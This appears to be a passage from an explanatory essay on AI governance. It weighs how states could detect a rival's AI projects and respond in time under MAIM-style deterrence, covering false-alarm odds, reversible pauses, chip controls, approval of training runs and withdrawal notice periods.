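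MAIM would shorten the response time, but it depends on seeing a rival's progress early enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that governments could do this. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers by releasing R1, a strong model developed for much less money than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to interpret, and work spread across many laboratories is harder to follow. Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its methods, so the monitoring could provoke a crisis.

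Hendrycks has suggested that one possible red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. He expects such an "intelligence recursion" to take months and be visible from outside. MIRI replies that this leaves almost no margin for error. Automation also increases gradually, so a developer could keep taking small steps without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR's assessment didn't allow outsiders to confirm why progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service might steal better evidence, but it couldn't count on doing so.

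MIRI also sees a circular problem. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but governments need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could instead threaten other assets until a rival opened its laboratories, but this would be blackmail and could lead to war.

Even well-timed sabotage may only delay a rival. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving saboteurs without obvious targets. They warn that in the meantime, governments that can no longer sabotage a data centre covertly might fire missiles at it and risk nuclear war.

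Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, answers that a recursion is the most plausible way to gain one. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one, but the faster progress accelerates, the less time rivals have to notice the recursion and sabotage it. MAIM therefore works best when a recursion is fast enough to frighten governments but still leaves them time to interrupt it.

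### The price of haste

A short window encourages governments to act on weak evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance in a given month that a rival is running a forbidden project. A monitoring system detects 90% of real projects and raises a false alarm in 5% of innocent months. After one alarm, the chance that the project is real is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

If a second, independent check of the same quality also finds a violation, the chance that the violation is real rises from 15% to 77%, and a third positive result raises it to 98%. If each check takes two weeks, a government with a year to spare can easily wait for all three, but one with only 12 days to respond has to decide after the first, when the alarm is probably false. Waiting for three positive results also has a drawback, because only 73% of real projects would be detected by all three checks.

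Independent checks are also hard to find, because one innocent activity can mislead several of them. Satellite analysts, customs officials and spies might all find a large purchase of chips suspicious, even if the chips are for a national cloud service. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore ask what slower but more reliable "secondary verification", such as inspections or log reviews, could follow a first alarm.

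Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could form very different views of who is ahead. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming attack could make both of them quick to use force in a crisis. The suspected government may also expect an attack and strike first. A false alarm can therefore cause a war even if the government that raised it would have preferred to wait.

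If governments can't improve the evidence in time, they can make the first response reversible. An owner who switches off chips because of a false alarm loses money, but a missile strike can't be undone. In an agreement with a short window, every party should therefore accept in advance the emergency pause described earlier. Sabotage and strikes should be reserved for cases where a party refuses to pause or the evidence has held up under further checks.

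### Catching preparations or preventing violations

Governments can also try to avoid such short windows. MIRI would set the red lines earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of compute. Unrecorded chip purchases, undeclared construction and secret recruitment would then be violations in themselves, and inspectors could discover them before training began.

This helps most against hidden projects. Under the earlier estimates of detection and response, the 22-month project has a 77% chance of success. Buying the chips and building the site might add 16 months to four years. If outsiders are as likely to discover the project in those months as in later ones, the chance of success falls to between 59% and 34%. The gain disappears if the violator hid its chips and finished the building before signing. Earlier alarms will also be false more often, since many innocent projects need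 chips and buildings, but the response can be milder, such as holding a shipment or visiting a construction site.

Early signs are much less useful against violations at declared data centres, where the chips and buildings are lawful, or against the theft of weights. Those violations call for prevention. For example, the draft treaty would require approval for larger training runs, and inspectors would check that those runs used only methods on an approved list. An unapproved run would be a violation whatever its purpose, so the parties wouldn't lose weeks arguing about it. Chips that stop working without regular permission would go further, because the other parties could respond simply by withholding permission.

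| Remedy | Detection delay | Response time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for chips, construction and recruitment | Evidence can arrive before training starts | Milder, quicker responses become possible | Longer, because preparations now count |
| Prior approval for training | Shorter, because inspectors don't have to prove a purpose | Little change | Little change |
| Chips that need permission to run | Short if a tampered chip reveals itself | Close to zero while the lock works | Longer by the time needed to break the lock |
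| Dismantling the chips | Shorter, because any large cluster is a violation | Longer for parties that would have to rebuild before restarting | A decade or more |

Each preventive measure can fail. An approval requirement doesn't stop a government from training without asking, so inspectors still have to look for unapproved runs. A government that controls the building where its chips are kept can attack the locks on them, and if it breaks the locks secretly, its rivals may keep relying on them. Barnett and Scher list the breakout time for secret chip production and secret data centres as open research questions, so nobody can yet say how much time even strict controls on chips would buy.

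Withdrawal rules can also provide some warning. Finke recommends four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites have notice periods that short. In the fast case, a government that gave four months' notice and kept to its limits until the notice expired would need another five months to reach a decisive capability, giving its rivals nine months to react. A longer notice period would give more warning, but also give a government in a hurry more reason to cheat.

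Limiting the growth of compute would stop Gan's window from shrinking. Dismantling existing chips would lengthen breakout time much further, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could take a decade or more to rebuild. They would still keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI models, relying instead on strong monitoring and willingness to enforce the agreement. Keeping the chips would also let the honest parties restart quickly if they discovered a hidden project late. If everyone had dismantled their chips, a violator with a secret stock might keep its lead for years while the others rebuilt.
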